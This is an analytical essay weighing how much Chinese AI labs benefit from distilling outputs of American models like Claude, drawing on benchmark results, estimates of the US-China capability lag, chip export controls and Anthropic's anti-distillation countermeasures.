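*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) does report scores from before training. The student was Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The student was trained only on what OpenAI shows its customers, which is the model's visible outputs and summaries of its reasoning. Its score rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, where an agent has to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps. Using an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the teacher made it possible to separate the effect of the teacher's actions from that of the summaries. Training on the actions alone raised the small student from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, and adding short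 summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. A larger student, Qwen3-32B, went from 12% to 25% on the actions alone.

So agents can learn a good deal from a teacher whose full reasoning they never see. But this student started at 3%, which left a lot of room to improve, and the 28% it reached is still far below the best models. A Chinese model that already solves most of the benchmark is unlikely to gain another 25 points.

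### How much of the credit goes to distillation?

In February, Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes research by the company that found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the labs had harvested. The research also found that the gains can spread to subjects the exchanges barely cover, including biology and cybersecurity, but the report gives no scores for any of these findings. Gudibande and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2023. Reasoning traces could explain the difference, since a general method of working through problems is useful in many subjects.

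Lambert, the best-known sceptic, wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve after pre-training. He points out that using a teacher's outputs well is itself a research problem, since they sometimes make the student worse. He also thinks that Chinese labs have excellent reinforcement learning systems of their own. But he accepts in Interconnects that distillation can bring "massive performance boosts" in a skill for which a lab has no training pipeline of its own, and that the exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model.

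Some of his argument is out of date. In February he thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, because they were "only scratching the surface" of what training needs. Anthropic has since attributed 80 times as many to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The s1 result also suggests that even 150,000 exchanges could matter more than he thought, since that is 150 times the size of the s1 dataset. The better reason to doubt a large effect is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own, whereas the s1 student had not been trained to reason at length.

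Another sceptical argument is that Anthropic's February count of exchanges for MiniMax was almost 90 times its count for DeepSeek, yet nobody thinks MiniMax's models were better by anything like that margin. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of benefit, but the benefit could still be large. The labs had different base models and amounts of computing power, and the counts are incomplete. A lab that is behind also has more reason to distil, so the heaviest users could have weaker models even if distillation works very well.

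A student can learn from a teacher near its own level, because two models with similar average scores can be good at different things. Lambert himself wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than any other model at navigating long agentic tasks, and so worth learning from, though he expected that advantage to fade within months. The overall gain may still be small. In DeepSeek's experiment the distilled student ended up 7 points below R1, and a student that had started at that level would have had little left to copy. But a student can also overtake its teacher. Lambert's example is Claude Sonnet, which for a time was Anthropic's best model even though, he says, Anthropic had distilled it from versions of the larger Opus.

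Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, a model with a trillion parameters, from scratch without distilling other companies' models. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so a model can reach a very high level in competition mathematics without learning from Claude. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software work, it scored 52.8%, while the wiki lists Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. The models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to distillation, but it fits Lambert's view that a good teacher model helps most with agentic work. Microsoft can also buy far more computing power than any of the accused labs, so its results are weaker evidence of what they could have done without distillation.

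Lambert's argument comes closest to Anthropic's on computing power. A lab with enough chips can generate training data with its own models, and his institute used millions of GPU hours to do so for Olmo 3. Chinese labs are short of chips, but when they send requests to Claude, the data is generated on Anthropic's chips. He thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes that the student model's ability also depends on the computing power available to train it. So distillation reduces the number of chips a lab needs, but the lab still needs chips for training.

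### Why a few exchanges can matter more than millions

Sceptics are probably right that pre-training and reinforcement learning account for most of the computing behind a strong Chinese model. But that doesn't settle how much the model owes to its teacher, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to strengthen. Suppose a student makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt has a chance p of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is

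1 − (1 − p)^16.

If p is 0.1%, the student gets at least one success on only 1.6% of the problems and learns almost nothing from the rest. If a few thousand examples from a teacher raise p to 5%, the student gets at least one success on 56% of them. The examples would be a tiny part of the training data, but without them most of the reinforcement learning would be wasted. Lambert thinks distillation matters most at this stage, when developers use the teacher's examples to give the student its first reasoning habits before reinforcement learning begins.

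A lab can also get a lot of training out of a small amount of data if the data consists of tasks. If Claude writes 10,000 programming tasks with tests, at 2,000 tokens each, the lab receives 20 million tokens. A student model that attempts every task 64 times, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, then produces 12.8 billion tokens, which the tests can grade without further help from Claude. Using Claude as the grader is less efficient because every attempt needs another request. Lambert doubts that this helps much, because graders are messy and a model like Fable is too expensive to use that way.

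By contrast, a lab could collect 100 million coding sessions and find that most of them repeat what its model can already do. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for particular skills, especially agentic coding at labs that were behind in it, but nobody has published evidence that it holds for a Chinese model as a whole. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same base model twice, with and without Claude's outputs, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Alibaba or Moonshot could do this, but neither has much reason to publish the result.

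## What do the claims imply for how far China is behind?

Without such an experiment, people argue from the scores of finished models. They can compare these scores in two ways, which can give quite different impressions. The capability gap is the difference in measured performance between the best US and best Chinese models on a given date. The lag is the time between a US model first reaching a given level of performance and a Chinese model first reaching it.

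### Points and months

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). SCSP reads the gap between US and Chinese models off Epoch's chart as about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 (when DeepSeek released R1) and 9 in November 2025. It also gives later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of 5. The chart readings are approximate, but the two from 2025 are close to the gaps in Epoch's own scores, where R1 was 3.3 points behind OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was 8.9 behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

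Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, 9 points is about eight months of progress and 5 points is about four. This conversion is rough. The 26 points of 2023 would come to almost two years, but the longest lag Epoch reports is 14 months, probably because GPT-4 was such a large jump. The scores are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking is 4.2 points wide, or nearly four months of progress.

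The two measures can give very different lags, as they do for K3. Fable came out in June 2026 and K3 on 16 July. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and trailed only Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. No American model on sale before June ranked higher, so by that count K3 was only weeks behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up". But K3 also scored 5 points below Fable, which is about four months of progress at the average rate. Both figures are correct, because a model released just after a big jump in American scores can be well behind in points but only weeks behind in time.

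Most published estimates of the lag are longer than that. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives one in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), and The Decoder reports another from Britain's AI Security Institute. Two others come from inside DeepSeek. Li (2026) reports the view of the company's founder in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. The News International reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers in *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), but doesn't say how it learned of the estimate.

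| Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, from NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, from The Decoder | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Liang Wenfeng, from Li | China's AI industry, July 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
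| DeepSeek researchers, from The News International | DeepSeek, October 2026 | about 3 to 6 months |

CAISI's overall estimate predates K3, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that V4 was then the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models is more recent but isn't limited to China. Its average gap of 8 points would be seven months at 14 points a year, but Epoch reports four months, perhaps because the best score rose faster than usual in 2026.

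None of this shows how much Chinese labs gained from distillation. A model gets the same score whether its developer wrote the training data or took it from Claude. SCSP, which wants the US to protect its lead, accepts that convergence "does not establish causation" and that Chinese engineers have made real gains of their own.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. The gap was smallest in January 2025, before any of the campaigns for which Anthropic has counted tens of millions of requests. From then until July 2026, the top American score rose by about 21 points and the top Chinese score by about 19. A sceptic can say that a huge increase in distillation failed to close the gap. Anthropic can answer that China would have fallen much further behind without it. Chinese labs can also learn from American ones without sending requests to their models. For example, OpenAI's release of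 o1 showed other labs that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile.

### How a teacher shortens the lag

Suppose a Chinese lab gets some skill entirely from an American model. Counting from the day the American company finishes that model, the lab's lag is

W + C + T + R

where W is the wait until the company releases the model, C is the time to collect exchanges, T is the time to train on them, and R is the time to test and release the result.

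In a hypothetical case, an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. A Chinese lab then collects data for a month, trains for two months, and needs another month before release, so its model comes out on 1 July. That is six months after the American model was finished, but published estimates compare release dates, so they would show a four-month lag.

The same observed lag of four months can go with different independent lags, depending on when the lab would have reached the same level without access to the teacher. If it would have done so on 1 November, its independent lag is eight months, and access to the teacher saved four months. If it would have done so on 1 August, its independent lag is five months, and access saved one month.

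Collection can start almost as soon as a model is released. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that the data was for, and saw it switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. So C can begin on the day of release and overlap with T, though this doesn't show that MiniMax collected all it needed in a day. The other steps may also be quick. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot used Fable to develop K3, then Moonshot collected the data, trained on it and announced the result in little more than a month. In that case, much of a distiller's lag could be W, which the American company controls.

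In this model the observed lag can't be longer than the independent lag, because a lab that could progress faster on its own would do so. The only published figure for the difference comes from the same DeepSeek researchers, who reportedly thought their lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to distillation. That would make the independent lag 3 to 6 months longer than the observed one. This is a second-hand estimate for one company, although *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit for Chinese models.

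The best objection is that a lab without a teacher model would move engineers and chips to making its own data. Chinese labs have shown that they can find new methods when they have to. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that being unable to "simply scale up compute" had forced the company to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which is built on a 750-billion-parameter model, match models three or four times that size. Liang blames the lag mainly on a lack of computing power. If he is right, losing a teacher matters less than losing chips, though a lab that has to generate its own training data needs more chips. The observed lag probably does understate how far behind Chinese labs would be on their own, but I expect the difference to be months rather than years for a lab as strong as DeepSeek.

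### Can a distiller overtake its teacher?

Every model that held the top ECI score between 2023 and December 2025, when Epoch's series ends, was American. This record fits the idea that labs can't take the lead through distillation, because a teacher model can't supply examples of something it is unable to do, but a shortage of chips would produce the same record.

K3 is a difficult case for this view. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 on which K3 outperformed Fable. If Moonshot did distil Fable, K3 beat the model it was trained on in about a third of the tests, though Moonshot chose which tests to publish. A lab can get a model to outperform its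 teacher by training it on the outputs of several models with different strengths and then adding its own reinforcement learning.

American companies also learn from Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models, and Fortune reports that the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. So Chinese labs can get ahead in particular skills, or at least offer something that American developers would rather use than rebuild.

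It is harder to see how a lab could take the overall lead mainly by distillation, partly because American companies don't sell access to all their models, and outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example from spring 2026. Kimi K2.6 came out in April and scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. That suggests a lag of two months at most. But the commenter says Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and puts the true gap at about six months. Unreleased models would make the lag between public releases understate the true gap even if no lab used distillation.

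Whether labs that distill US models can overtake American companies matters most if those companies slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the US, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. If the American companies paused, a lab that relied on distillation would soon have no stronger models to learn from, while one with strong homegrown research would keep improving and might pass them. Two labs with the same four-month lag today could be in very different positions a year into a pause.

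### Do public benchmarks flatter distilled models?

A developer that trains on another model's outputs can choose requests that resemble well-known tests. If imitation helps mainly on tasks that the examples cover, as Gudibande and colleagues found, a model trained this way should do worse on tests that its developer hasn't seen.

K3's results look a bit like that. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when government institutes tested its ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder, this lends support to the distillation allegations. One possible reason is that American companies restrict what their public models will do in offensive hacking, so a lab training on those models' outputs would collect few examples of it. But Moonshot may also have put little effort into K3's hacking ability, which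 would give the same result without any distillation.

Benchmark scores can mislead without distillation too. Any lab can train towards public tests using its own data, and American labs have the same incentive to do so as Chinese ones. Blaming distillation would require evidence that scores drop more on unpublished tests for heavily distilled models than for similar models trained without distillation, and no such comparison seems to exist.

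Other evidence suggests that the Chinese gains are real. The AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that open models lagged by six to ten months at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months in its later analysis, so the evidence of progress doesn't come only from the developers. Companies also pay to use Chinese models. Fortune reports that DoorDash gives Kimi some of its lower-level work, which would be odd if the model were good only at benchmarks. But K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and a business may accept a somewhat weaker model at that discount.

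### The argument over chip controls

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and critics of the policy often cite strong Chinese models as proof that it has failed. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that if much of the progress in these models comes from American models, it doesn't show that Chinese engineers can innovate around a chip shortage. Anthropic added that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it as well. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was asking for tighter controls on the grounds that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation.

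In an investigation carried by AsiaOne, Reuters concluded that distillation could undercut the chip controls if Chinese developers can build on the capabilities of American models.

Both sides think that distillation lets a lab do more with fewer chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the controls add six months to China's lag and distillation removes four of them. Anthropic could say that the controls still add two months, and would add all six if American companies blocked access. A critic could say that the US gets only two months in return for the policy's downsides. Which argument is stronger depends on whether access can be blocked, and the growth in Anthropic's own counts between February and September is not an encouraging sign that it can.

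Anthropic's point about chips is only partly convincing, because a distiller needs its own chips to train a model but not to generate the data. Without an estimate of how much distillation contributes, no result would count against the argument, since distillation could be given as the reason if Chinese models catch up, and export controls if they fall behind.

The controls also let Chinese labs legally rent American chips in data centres abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) says The Information found that Nvidia chips overseas had been crucial to developing K3. So K3 doesn't show that a lab can succeed without advanced American chips, however much it learned from Claude. The Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals on 19 November. A data centre outside the US now needs a licence to give Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100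 chips provide.

### October 2026 as a test

If Anthropic's October 2026 countermeasures really cut harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, several Chinese labs lost most of one source of training data within a short time. That is likely as close as outsiders will get to an experiment testing how much those labs' progress depends on the outputs of US models.

If distillation matters a great deal, the next models from labs that relied on Claude should fall behind their earlier trend. The shortfall should be largest in agentic coding and tool use, and smaller in competition mathematics, where the labs have less need of a teacher model. If distillation matters little, the labs should keep improving at about the same rate in every area. Even if distillation has large effects, the slowdown might be modest, because 1% of Alibaba's earlier traffic would still be plenty for fine-tuning.

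So far there has been little to measure. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, but built it on an existing model. Its flagship, GLM-5.5, was due the same month and is late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay before then. Someone familiar with Moonshot also said that safeguards had slowed its work. These accounts are the best evidence yet that distillation matters to these labs, because they come from people close to the labs rather than from their accusers. But the sources are anonymous, and a lab that misses a deadline may prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own engineering.

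Labs that lose access to Claude can train on the outputs of other models. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* named DeepSeek and Moonshot among the labs targeting GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Moonshot has since begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to a Reuters report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. The labs also still have whatever they collected from Claude over the summer, which will stay useful until newer Claude models have skills that the old exchanges lack. Anthropic's countermeasures may do little to stop labs from buying transcripts from data vendors, as SenseTime allegedly did.

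Chips are the biggest complication, because the new rule came only weeks after the countermeasures. Moonshot rents computing power abroad and recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. If it lost all overseas access, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

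That difference could help distinguish the effects of a chip shortage from those of losing Claude. A chip shortage should hold back Moonshot more than Z.ai, and should hurt mathematics as well as coding. Losing Claude should hurt coding and tool use at both labs. The overall score will be less informative. If the DeepSeek researchers are right, losing distillation completely would add 3 to 6 months to the lag, or about 3.5 to 7 ECI points at the recent rate of progress. The confidence interval for a single model can be more than 4 points wide, so one good or disappointing release won't be enough to identify the cause.
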